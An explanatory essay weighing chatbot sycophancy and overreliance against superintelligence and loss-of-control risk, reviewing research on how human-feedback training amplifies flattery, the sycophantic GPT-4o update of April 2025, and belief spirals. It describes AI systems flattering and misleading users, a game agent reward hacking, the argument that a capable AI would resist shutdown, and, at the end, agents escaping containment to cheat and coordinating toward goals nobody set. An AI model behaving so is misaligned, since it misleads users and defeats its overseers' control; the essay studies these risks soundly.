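# Chatbot Sycophancy and Overreliance Compared with Superintelligence Risk: Which Should AI Safety Put First?

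## What sycophancy, deference and superintelligence risk mean

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT tend to agree with their users, sometimes even when the users are plainly in the wrong. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge something they have done. One poster had found no rubbish bins in a park and left their bags on a tree branch. A human reply said the poster was at fault because visitors to a park without bins should take their rubbish home, and added that bins attract vermin. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, gave the opposite verdict, calling the poster's "intention to clean up after yourselves" "commendable" and the lack of bins unfortunate.

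A few bags in a tree do little damage, but a very large number of people now take questions of this kind to chatbots, and many accept the answer without checking it. Some researchers think this everyday pattern is an underrated danger. They want AI safety, the field that tries to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, to shift some of its effort to this problem from the risk that AI far more capable than people will escape human control. Others think loss of control has to come first, and some doubt that anyone can separate the two problems.

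ChatGPT has a large audience. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives a figure of 1.2 billion weekly users at the end of September. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports about the same number for ChatGPT in early December, up from more than 900 million in February. In July, less than four years after ChatGPT's launch, OpenAI announced that it had more than a billion active users (BNN Bloomberg, *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users*, 2026). People also use ChatGPT more over time. According to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026), users sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, and had tried twice as many kinds of task. Those are OpenAI's own counts, and the sample excludes anyone under 18 and anyone who sent no messages in the first four weeks.

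*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites one survey in which nearly a third of US teenagers reported having "serious conversations" with an AI instead of a person, and another in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had sought relationship advice from an AI. These figures don't measure how often the answers were sycophantic or how often people believed them, which are separate matters and need separate terms.

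### Sycophancy towards claims and towards people

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to agree with, praise or affirm a user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. Most early research measured it with factual questions. A researcher takes a question with a known answer, such as which country grew the most rice in 2020, adds a hint of the asker's opinion ("I think it's India") and checks whether the model's answer shifts towards the hint. This method works well for a user who believes that Nice is the capital of France, but it doesn't apply to the case of the rubbish bags, because the poster made no false claim.

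For cases like that one, Cheng and colleagues introduced the term social sycophancy, meaning sycophancy towards a person's actions, self-image or side in a quarrel. They based it on sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the self-image a person tries to keep up in company. People want approval and don't want others to impose on them, so a model can flatter them by praising them or by not challenging them. One user, after some bad falls on a longboard and a near miss with a car, asked how to become more fearless. A human reply pointed out that the fear was normal and worth listening to. GPT-4o's reply contained no real praise, but it offered strategies for rebuilding confidence without questioning the request.

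Social sycophancy can look like disagreement. Cheng and colleagues (*Science*, 2026) give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply flatters the user while contradicting what they said, so a test for agreement with stated claims would miss it.

It is hard to decide how much affirmation is too much in social sycophancy. Factual claims can be checked against the truth, but for advice the researchers had to compare models with human replies and with the verdicts of the Reddit forum. They acknowledge that the forum may reflect the norms of a particular population, though their results held up when paid online workers did the judging. A stranger's bluntness may also be the wrong standard for somebody in distress. The 2025 paper counts reassurance without criticism as one of its five sycophantic behaviours, but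 a person worried about an unanswered text message may need that reassurance. The measured gap is therefore good evidence that models affirm more than humans do, but whether they affirm too much depends on the case. The evidence that they do is much stronger in cases where a crowd agreed that the user had behaved badly.

### Deference, overreliance and offloading

Sycophancy is a property of a chatbot's answer, while deference concerns how the user responds to it. Epistemic deference means adopting a belief or judgement because a source holds it, without weighing the reasons oneself. The term implies no blame, since people defer to doctors and railway timetables every day. Fluent conversation encourages deference to chatbots by leading people to treat them "as they would a friend or a trusted expert" (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*).

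Sycophancy and deference can each occur without the other. Suppose the user who posted about the rubbish bags finds GPT-4o's praise absurd and goes back to the park to fetch the bags. The answer was sycophantic, but the user did not defer to it. Now suppose a tenant asks a chatbot whether she may stop paying rent until her landlord fixes the boiler. She hopes for a yes but is told no, and she pays without checking further. She has deferred to an answer that was not sycophantic.

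Sycophancy also differs from deference in that the chatbot's answer shifts towards the user's opinion, rather than the user's opinion towards the answer. When both happen, people hear their own opinion repeated by what seems to be an outside authority, and they may not notice. In the experiments behind the *Science* article, participants rated sycophantic and non-sycophantic chatbots as equally objective, according to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026).

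Overreliance means relying on an AI more than its accuracy on the task justifies, so it depends on the machine as much as on the person. A tenant who trusts a chatbot about local tenancy law is being sensible if the chatbot is nearly always right. The same trust is overreliance if the chatbot is right two times in three and a phone call to an advice line would have settled the matter. A better model can therefore turn overreliance into reasonable reliance without anyone changing their habits. Overreliance also does not require a belief that the AI is right. A programmer who ships AI-written code without testing it may have no opinion about whether it works.

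Cognitive offloading, the broadest and most benign of these terms, means handing a mental task to an outside aid, such as a shopping list. *Belief Offloading in Human-AI Interaction* (Guingrich, Mehta and Bhatt, 2026) gives the further example of passwords saved on a computer. The offloaded skill may weaken through disuse. The paper cites the "Google effect", in which people do not bother to remember what they expect they can look up again.

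### When the thing handed over is a belief

Guingrich and her co-authors focus mainly on a special case they call belief offloading, which means using an outside resource to form, maintain or revise a belief. They set three conditions for it, which one of their examples illustrates. A user asks a chatbot to help word a message to a romantic partner about something the partner has done. Drafting the message is ordinary cognitive offloading, but the chatbot's reply also affirms the user's frustration and suggests that the partner was inconsiderate.

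- **Uptake.** The user comes to believe that the partner does not respect them, and the chatbot's output is a real part of the reason why. Looking up a fact the user already knew would not count. The user may still feel that the belief is entirely their own.
- **Formation.** The user reasons from the belief or acts on it, for instance by starting an argument. Acting on it tends to strengthen it.
- **Integration.** The belief lasts beyond the conversation and goes on guiding what the user thinks and does in the relationship.

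Guingrich and colleagues contrast this with delegation, in which a person has the AI gather the arguments but makes the final decision ("research this; I'll decide").

The formal definition of belief offloading requires all three conditions, but the paper also allows that a case may qualify on the first two, with the third, integration, marking when the belief becomes stable. Under the strict definition, an experiment that questions people straight after one conversation, as the *Science* experiments did, cannot demonstrate belief offloading, because it does not measure whether the belief lasts.

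Sycophancy also fits the conditions less neatly than the example suggests. If the user was already convinced that the partner was inconsiderate, the chatbot helped them keep a belief they already had. The general definition covers maintaining a belief, but the uptake condition, read literally, is about adopting one. This is an awkward gap in a theory of how chatbots affect people, since sycophantic answers mainly confirm what people already think. The paper is also conceptual. It does not estimate how common belief offloading is, and it leaves open which signs predict that uptake will become lasting.

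### Superintelligence, misalignment and loss of control

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at almost every mental task, a definition close to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's. A system that outdoes every mathematician at proofs does not qualify on that basis alone. In the usual account of how superintelligence might arrive, AI becomes good enough at AI research to improve itself, and each improved version then makes further improvements faster. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) traces this account back to the computer scientist I. J. Good in 1965.

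Misalignment means that an AI system pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. It requires no malice and arguably no will. Brookings describes an agent that developers trained to collect as many points as possible in a racing game, assuming that points would go to the winner. The agent learned to go round in circles picking up points and never finished the race.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or steer AI systems. The racing agent never reached it, because its developers could switch it off. Bostrom illustrated the argument that misalignment could lead to this state with an imaginary AI told to make paper clips, which would make fewer of them if somebody turned it off. By the same reasoning, a sufficiently capable system with almost any goal would have a reason to prevent people from turning it off, even if nobody had given it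 the aim of surviving.

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, which includes futures where people survive but never regain a say over what happens to them. In May 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI "should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement contains no comparison with other harms from AI, so a person could sign it and still think that sycophancy gets too little attention.

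### "Near-term" and "speculative"

People often call chatbot harms "near-term" and superintelligence risk "long-term", which makes it easy to call the second "speculative" as well. This division dates back to at least 2014, when the physicist Stephen Hawking and the AI researchers Max Tegmark and Stuart Russell warned that AI's short-term impact depends on who controls it and its long-term impact on "whether it can be controlled at all".

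A July 2025 Brookings commentary reported that policymakers tend to dismiss existential risk as "overblown and speculative". It recommended that they and researchers spend most of their effort on more urgent AI harms, while conceding that the larger problem will eventually need an answer. Its main reason was that human-level AI seemed remote, with "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary technician. That reason no longer holds, as AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories. The commentary also said that the industry itself expected human-level AI "by 2030, or sooner", and some forecasters now think AI could take over within years.

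If they are right, the "long-term" danger would arrive before many of today's schoolchildren have left school, while the effect of chatbots on those children's judgement might take decades to show. Nobody has yet been able to follow a ChatGPT user for even five years. Guingrich and colleagues describe a manager who starts by consulting AI rankings of job applicants and ends up judging people by the AI's criteria, and study groups whose members gradually converge on the same AI-guided explanations. These examples are plausible, but they are conjectures about slow change, so they too can fairly be called "speculative" and "long-term".

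"Speculative" describes the evidence for a danger, and researchers have measured part of each danger and inferred the rest. They have measured sycophancy and its immediate effects on people in experiments, and they have observed small systems pursuing the wrong goal. The lasting effects of chatbots on a society are an inference, and so is an AI takeover. The inference to takeover is longer because such an event has no precedent, whereas researchers could follow chatbot users for ten years to learn the lasting effects. Calling the takeover scenario speculative is therefore partly fair as a comment on the evidence, but it has no bearing on how soon a takeover could happen.

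### The main positions

Those who would put everyday reliance first argue that it already harms a great many people, and some add that talk of extinction distracts from this harm. Those who would put loss of control first answer that an irreversible catastrophe outweighs harms from which people can recover. A third group holds that the two are one problem, because human feedback training, which adjusts a model towards answers that people rate highly, could produce both today's flattering chatbots and more capable systems that deceive their overseers. And some think people could lose control through deference itself, by handing one judgement after another to AI until they have little influence left, without any takeover. They call this gradual disempowerment.

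## How chatbots learn to flatter and why people believe them

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. At that stage it may agree with a mistaken user or correct them, depending on which reply looks more like that text. The tendency to agree often grows during the extra training that developers add to make the model helpful and safe. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, call this unusual among the faults of language models because that training is meant to reduce misalignment. RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.

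### From paired answers to a trained chatbot

Human feedback training starts with a prompt and two answers that the model has written to it. A human rater reads both and picks the better one. The developers collect a great many of these choices and use them to train a second model, the preference model, which gives any answer a numerical score. Most developers fit the scores with a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

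P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of the two answers, and e is about 2.718. If the scores are equal, each answer has an even chance of winning. A lead of one point gives answer A a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores until these predicted chances match the raters' choices as closely as possible, so the raters never have to score answers themselves.

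The chatbot then writes new answers, the preference model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With nothing to hold it back, the chatbot could drift into odd text that happens to score well, so developers also penalise it for moving away from the original model. Training therefore tries to maximise

average score − (1/β) × distance from the original model

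where the distance is a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) and β sets how hard the training pushes. When β is large, the penalty counts for little. The ideal solution is simple: the trained model gives each answer its old probability multiplied by e^(β × score), scaled so that the probabilities add up to one.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong one

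Suppose a user says something false, the original model is equally likely to agree or to correct them, and raters pick the agreeing answer 55% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, the agreeing answer then scores about 0.2 points more than the correction. If β is 1, the trained model agrees 55% of the time, as the raters did. It agrees 73% of the time if β is 5, 88% if β is 10, and 98% if β is 20, even though the raters only slightly preferred agreement.

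Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a behaviour more common when that behaviour is over-represented among the answers that score well. When training pressure is light, sycophancy rises if agreeing answers score higher on average than corrections. The size of the effect also depends on the original model. If it almost always answers correctly whatever the user thinks, it will seldom produce an agreeing answer, so training has little to amplify.

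Training can push a model away from agreement even when most raters favour it in most comparisons, because the effect depends on the average strength of their preferences, measured in log-odds. For example, raters might prefer the agreeing answer by 55% to 45% in nine pairs of answers, but reject it by 95% to 5% in a tenth, where it is dangerous. The strong preference in the tenth pair outweighs the weak preferences in the other nine, so training pushes the model towards correction.

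To measure how often preference models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions that hinted at a user's mistaken view. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and the researchers scored them all with publicly available preference models. The endorsing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a chatbot write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. Choosing from more answers made the result more sycophantic on the questions where endorsing answers had scored higher, and more truthful on the rest.

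Human feedback training therefore doesn't turn every answer into flattery, and truthful answers scored higher on most of these questions. But a chatbot still agreed with users' mistakes more often after the full training than before it. The mathematics assumes unlimited data and perfect optimisation, and companies' private preference models may favour flattery more or less than the public ones do.

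The amplification requires an existing bias, and Mrinank Sharma and colleagues reported evidence of one in their 2023 paper *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. They found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after allowing for truthfulness and other qualities. Raters may find such a response kinder, or they may share the user's mistake and think the correction is wrong. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this second cause is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answers, but they did not test this.

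### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

People who press ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are rating answers to their own questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what happened after the company gave those ratings a larger part in training. It released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT over 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

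OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and incorporated fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". This is OpenAI's early assessment, and the company published no experiment that separated the effect of the thumbs data from the rest. The assessment fits the theory well and suggests that other reward signals can keep a bias in the ratings under control.

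Before launch, the update generally scored well on standard evaluations, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and no evaluation in the release process measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease and launched the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call". The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the update had trained the model partly on the same thing.

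By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### What agreement does to a careful user's beliefs

The company could compare its model with an earlier one, but a user sees only the answers. Suppose a woman is 60% sure that a colleague took credit for her work, and she asks a chatbot. She assumes it would agree with her 80% of the time if she were right and 30% of the time if she were wrong. The chatbot agrees. Using Bayes' rule, she multiplies her odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5 to 1, by 0.8/0.3. That makes 4 to 1, so she is now 80% sure. A second agreement takes her to 91% and a third to about 97%.

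Her arithmetic is correct, but her assumption about the chatbot is wrong. A chatbot that always agrees would have agreed whether or not she was right, so each agreement should multiply her odds by 1, leaving her 60% sure however many times it agrees. If she had started out 60% sure that the colleague was innocent, the same chatbot would have made her 97% sure of that. Even an honest chatbot should raise her confidence by less than she calculates, because asking one adviser the same question three times does not yield three independent opinions.

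Chatbots can mislead in this way through the examples they choose, even without giving an opinion. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, analyse a user who has seen a little evidence, forms a hypothesis and tells a chatbot about it. An unbiased source would reply with further examples drawn from the world, and with enough of them the user would settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot replies with examples that would be typical if the user's hypothesis were correct. Batista and Griffiths show that, averaged over many such users, beliefs are the same after the reply as before it. If 30% of users favoured an idea at the start, 30% will still favour it at the end. Each user, meanwhile, keeps seeing examples that fit their own idea and grows more confident in it, even without wishful thinking, because they wrongly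 believe the examples are a fair sample.

They tested this on 557 people with a version of a classic puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind it, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they told a chatbot their guess and how sure they were, and the chatbot gave them another sequence that was meant to help. Someone who guesses "goes up by two" learns very little from 8-10-12 but a good deal from 2-8-14, which fits the true rule but not the guess.

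When the chatbot drew its sequences from a random list of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. When OpenAI's GPT-5.1 chose the sequences using its default behavior, 5.9% did, about as few as the 8.4% for a chatbot instructed to confirm every guess. Participants' confidence, on a 0-to-100 scale, rose by about 5 points with the default chatbot and fell by 57 with the random sequences. Most people in the random group also failed to find the rule, but they learned that their guess was wrong.

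Another group talked to a chatbot that was instructed to praise their thinking but not told which sequences to offer. In that group 11.8% found the rule, so warm praise did no visible damage beyond that of the default chatbot. The puzzle was abstract, with nothing at stake. More people dropped out of the random group than any other before giving a final confidence rating. Batista and Griffiths also don't settle the cause. Training on human feedback is one possible cause, but the model may simply have taken a request for help as a request to check the guess.

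### Spirals of belief

In longer conversations, a user's growing confidence can affect what they say next, and so how the chatbot replies. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates this with an imaginary user who reasons perfectly. She starts undecided between a true claim and a false one, such as "vaccines are safe" and "vaccines are dangerous". In each round she voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current belief. The chatbot has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing towards the truth. Some of the time it reports one of them at random. The rest of the time it reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, inventing evidence if that helps.

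The researchers ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false claim. With an impartial chatbot, this almost never happened. It happened measurably more often when one reply in ten was sycophantic, and in half the conversations when every reply was. In the other half, the user became nearly certain of the truth, but with no better grounds, because by then she was only hearing her first opinion repeated. A chatbot that made up evidence at random, regardless of her opinion, did less harm at every level.

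Two obvious remedies helped but did not solve the problem. In one set of simulations, the chatbot could report only true evidence, and it still misled some users by leaving things out. It could tell a worried user about a real child's severe allergic reaction to a flu jab without mentioning a large study that found no link between vaccines and autism. In another set, the user knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic and tried to estimate how much. She quickly detected a chatbot that always flattered her, but one that flattered her in half its replies or fewer could still mislead her. The truthful chatbot was more dangerous to this wary user than one that could invent evidence, probably because selective truths are harder to detect than inventions.

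Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well real people could resist flattery. That holds for reasoning ability, but their simulated user has no source of information except the chatbot. A real person with doubts about a vaccine can ask a nurse, and may have a relative who will disagree with them. The simulations are therefore most relevant to people who have stopped listening to anyone else. Suspecting the chatbot of flattery may not be enough to protect such a person. Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, began to suspect that his chatbot was flattering him but continued to spiral.

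Real transcripts contain this kind of flattery. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that chatbots attributed grand significance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. One called an idea "exactly the kind of thing that becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The study examined delusional spirals, so the figure does not describe ordinary use.

In the simulations by Chandra and colleagues, the chatbot has no beliefs and only the user's views change. In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) argue that chatbots shift too, because everything said earlier in a conversation shapes the next reply. A folie à deux is a psychiatric condition in which two people share a delusion and reinforce it in each other. The group includes psychiatrists who report seeing similar patterns in British clinics. The researchers ran 300 simulated conversations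 about a worker whose team had not invited them to lunch. One copy of OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini played the worker, with varying degrees of paranoia, and another played a chatbot with one of six characters, ranging from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10.

Paranoia in each party's message predicted paranoia in the other's next message. A one-point difference in the worker's message went with a difference of about 0.45 points in the chatbot's reply, and in the other direction the figure was about 0.37. The first figure is more informative because it comes from an actual chatbot reacting to text, while the second comes from a language model imitating an anxious person. Dohnány and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that nobody knows how common such loops are among real users.

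People may fail to discount what a chatbot tells them because a speaker's confidence is normally a useful guide to whether to believe them, but chatbots write fluently and confidently whether or not they are right. Feeling that the chatbot is a friend may add to the effect, though the evidence for this is thin. In one study of general knowledge questions, how much people changed their minds depended more on how intelligent they thought the chatbot was than on whether they thought it was conscious.

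### What users choose

If people disliked flattery, their ratings would train chatbots not to flatter. An experiment by Braden Hall and William Hart, published in *Computers in Human Behavior* in 2026, suggests that people like flattery even when they can see the benefits of being challenged. Lee (2026) describes the study in *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* ("It is people who choose the AI that agrees"). Each of 438 participants discussed a current relationship problem of their choice with one of three chatbots: one that affirmed their thinking, one that challenged it, or a popular model with its default settings. People who talked to the affirming chatbot enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use the chatbot again. Those who talked to the challenging one felt that they had learned more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. The default model had much the same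 effect as the affirming one on enjoyment and depth of thought.

People can feel they have learned something without having learned it, and longer replies could partly be self-defence. Other studies have also found a preference for sycophantic chatbots. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political topics with 3,285 people. Participants consistently chose sycophantic chatbots over disagreeable ones, and brief conversations with the sycophantic ones left them with more extreme views and more certain of them. Cheng and colleagues found a similar preference in personal advice.

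Other evidence points the opposite way. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) found that although the default model used measurably sycophantic language, talking to it on average brought people's choices closer together and made them more accurate where a right answer existed. Making the model more sycophantic reduced how much people's choices converged. The study also found little sign that users' choices between models were pushing AI towards more distorting forms of flattery. A chatbot can evidently flatter people and still inform them, at least when it knows something they don't. The paper notes that sycophancy may do more to confirm people's views in politics and in conflicts between groups. The same may be true of the woman with the grievance against her colleague, because the chatbot has only her account to go on.

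### Training beyond human ratings

Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. For code and mathematics, they can reward answers that pass a set of tests or satisfy a proof checker, so agreeing with a user's mistake earns no reward. Shapira and colleagues note that if such a system does favour agreement, somebody has set up the checker wrongly. Automatic checking removes the pressure to agree where a checker exists, but no program can verify answers to personal questions, such as whether a user was right to stop speaking to her brother.

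For such questions, some developers have an AI model judge the answers against written principles. Anthropic introduced its version, Constitutional AI, in 2022. A principle can forbid flattery, and a rater with no personal stake in the conversation has less reason to favour it. The AI judge may still prefer answers that agree with the user, however, if human ratings shaped its own training. Companies also tend to combine methods, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, which became sycophantic even though the company's written guidelines discouraged it.

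A judge of either kind usually sees one answer at a time. OpenAI first explained the GPT-4o episode by saying that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, 2025). Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, argue that current training in general has this fault. They define alignment myopia as treating what users prefer in the moment as a reliable guide to what will benefit them over time. Reassurance after a quarrel feels good and earns a high rating, but months of it may leave a person less willing to put up with disagreement from friends. They say Constitutional AI depends less on users' preferences but still mostly evaluates isolated outputs, so it too would miss a harm that builds up over many conversations.

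Denton and colleagues, most of whom work at Google, compare chatbots with the systems that recommend videos and posts, which were first designed to maximise clicks and likes. When researchers and platforms recognised that clicks were a poor guide to users' interests, many of them switched to longer-term measures. These often tracked whether people kept coming back, which compulsive users also do. A chatbot company could repeat the mistake by replacing thumbs-up ratings with subscription renewals.

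Their paper synthesizes other people's research and argues for a new approach, but it includes no trained model to show that the approach works. They acknowledge several obstacles. Diary studies and surveys that follow people for months are hard to run on a large scale, and changes in someone's life are hard to trace to a particular chatbot behavior. The results also tend to arrive after the developers have finished training the model. And if a developer did train for users' long-term good against their stated preferences, somebody would have to decide what that good is, and people and cultures disagree about it.

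## The case for putting everyday reliance first

Critics of short-term training want companies to build chatbots differently. Some researchers and commentators draw a broader conclusion, that AI safety should treat everyday reliance on chatbots as one of its first concerns. Their reasons are scattered over many papers and essays, but together they form an argument with five premises:

1. Chatbots that flatter people and think for them are already doing harm.
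2. They reach a very large number of people.
3. Users like the behaviour that harms them, so competition between companies will not remove it.
4. The people affected cannot easily notice the harm.
5. The harm weakens the judgement that people need for handling every other risk, including the risks of AI itself.

Proponents conclude that AI safety should devote more of its effort to sycophancy and overreliance than it does now, even if that leaves less for superintelligence.

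### Who holds the premises, and how well they stand up

The futurist Jamais Cascio thinks AI is already doing harm. In his essay for *Overcoming Complacency and the Lure of Convenience*, a 2026 collection from Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, he writes that today's AI "can actively weaken every characteristic of human resilience", and he lists sycophancy, encouragement of suicide and a decline in critical thinking among its faults. In the same collection, Maggie Jackson, who writes about attention, points to people who consult a flattering chatbot about a quarrel and come away more sure of themselves and less willing to make up. Both essayists rely on other people's research, which gives good evidence that some harm is happening but much thinner evidence of how much.

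The *2026 U.S. Survey* (2026) from Elon's Imagining the Digital Future Center found in May that 27% of American adults who use the internet have significant emotional or social interactions with chatbots. These users confide in chatbots, ask them about important decisions and would be unhappy to lose them. With so many users, even a rare harm can affect many people. If one in a thousand of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users came to serious harm, that would be 1.2 million people, and even a rate of one in a million would mean 1,200. Nobody knows the true rate, so the number of users is mainly a reason to measure it.

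Several sources support the claim about markets. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), a proposal for governing human-like AI, calls for chatbots that are honest even when honesty leaves users less satisfied, and acknowledges that this conflicts with the engagement many companies want. Jackson likewise says that technology companies remove friction from their products to increase engagement and profit. For example, Freire and colleagues describe work by De Freitas and colleagues, who found that some companion apps, which companies market as friends or partners, send manipulative farewell messages when a user tries to leave.

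However, one app, Flourish, sent no such messages, so competition evidently does not force every company to behave this way. Users do not always choose the easiest product either. Jackson cites a study in which new users of a meditation app preferred a version that made them complete tutorials first. Cascio thinks sycophancy and "AI girlfriends" might still provoke a public backlash. The market may therefore correct some of the worst behaviour, especially when it becomes embarrassing, but there is little reason to expect it to do so quickly or completely.

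The best evidence that people fail to notice the harm comes from three experiments by Shaw and Nave, which Freire and colleagues also describe. The 1,372 participants worked on an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles in which the first answer that comes to mind is usually wrong. Some could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied how accurate its advice was. People who received faulty advice were less accurate than those who had no AI. Yet consulting the assistant made people more confident even when it led them to the wrong answer, so those it misled had no reason to complain.

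*Situating Vulnerability* adds that damage to beliefs typically doesn't show during use, and that the people least able to spot it include children, older adults with cognitive decline and anyone in acute distress. This could make the argument impossible to refute, since complaints would count as evidence of harm and a lack of complaints would be taken to mean the harm was hidden. Shaw and Nave avoided this problem by using puzzles with right answers and a comparison group without AI. The claim is much harder to test for personal advice, because there is rarely a known right answer to check it against.

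The claim that relying on AI weakens people's judgement distinguishes it from other habits that slowly harm many people who enjoy them, such as consuming sugary drinks. A society that reasons badly will probably handle pandemics, wars and the regulation of AI badly. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (2026) extends this worry from individuals to institutions. It argues that existing accounts of AI risk, even those that allow for gradual harm, are not designed to capture how AI can degrade the way institutions take in and respond to what the public wants. For instance, a town council that receives ten thousand AI-written letters may no longer be able to tell how many residents care.

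### *AI Epistemic Risks* and its three mechanisms

*AI Epistemic Risks* (Yang, Casper and colleagues, June 2026) develops the claim about judgement most fully. Its 30 authors include Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI. They define "epistemic risks" as risks to humanity's collective ability to form accurate beliefs, reason well and maintain a healthy information environment, and describe three main ways AI could damage that ability.

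One category is persuasion and manipulation. People can misuse AI to manipulate others for money or political gain, incite crime, radicalise someone or escalate a conflict. AI can also influence people harmfully without anyone intending it, and Yang and colleagues place sycophancy here, along with risks to mental health. On this view, a flattering chatbot belongs in the same category as a propaganda tool because of its effect on the user, although the motives behind the two are very different.

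Another mechanism is cognitive offloading. Yang and colleagues say AI makes this possible "in a qualitatively different way from previous technologies" and that it risks cognitive decline. People using a pocket calculator still have to decide what to calculate and whether the result makes sense, whereas a chatbot will do those things as well as the arithmetic if asked.

The remaining mechanism is feedback loops between people and AI, and between AI systems, which can narrow the range of ideas that people and AI systems draw on. Yang and colleagues say that these loops are already making ideas more alike and may eventually fragment them as well. The two effects could occur together. For example, two neighbours on opposite sides of a planning dispute might get similarly worded arguments from the same chatbot, each supporting the side its reader was already on.

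Yang and colleagues think the three mechanisms are likely to amplify one another. Suppose one of the neighbours enjoys having the chatbot agree with him, so he consults it about the next dispute. After a year he seldom works through such questions by himself, which makes him easier to mislead. He also posts the chatbot's arguments online, where other residents read them and an AI company collects them to train its next model. That model becomes a little more likely to give other users the same arguments.

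Wu, Kang and colleagues (2026) model this kind of loop mathematically in *Human–AI Co-Evolution and Epistemic Collapse*, using three variables: human cognition, data quality and the capability of AI models. People use an AI model, its output enters the pool of text, and developers retrain on that pool. Earlier research had mostly studied how offloading thinking to AI affects people separately from "model collapse", the deterioration of AI models that developers train repeatedly on AI-written text. The mathematical model can show how a decline might feed on itself, but only measurement can establish how strong the links are in reality.

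Yang and colleagues record evidence for each mechanism, but they claim only that people's reasoning could decline, not that it will. They also think AI could be "an unprecedented lever for improving epistemics", though they say this won't happen by default. *AI for epistemics the good the bad and the ugly* suggests it might not happen partly because most of the task may be getting people to want an accurate answer. A chatbot that can lay out the best arguments on both sides is of little use to someone who asks for only one side.

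The compounding decline that makes the paper alarming is an inference, like other claims about chatbots' lasting effects on society. Yang and colleagues say that "it may be critical to act before that capacity is eroded". People who worry about superintelligence argue similarly that the danger is serious and may be hard to reverse, so waiting for proof would be unwise.

Several of the paper's 30 authors also worry about superintelligence, so their authorship should not be taken as support for giving loss of control a lower priority. In *AI and Catastrophic Risk* (2023), Bengio warned that AI with superhuman abilities could emerge within a few years and that there was no guarantee people could control it. He returned to the subject in September 2026 with *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, about recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on tasks and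 coordinated towards goals nobody had given them, including cyber attacks. Dylan Hadfield-Menell helped write an early mathematical analysis of when an AI would let a person switch it off. Atoosa Kasirzadeh has written about both sudden takeover and a slow accumulation of harms.

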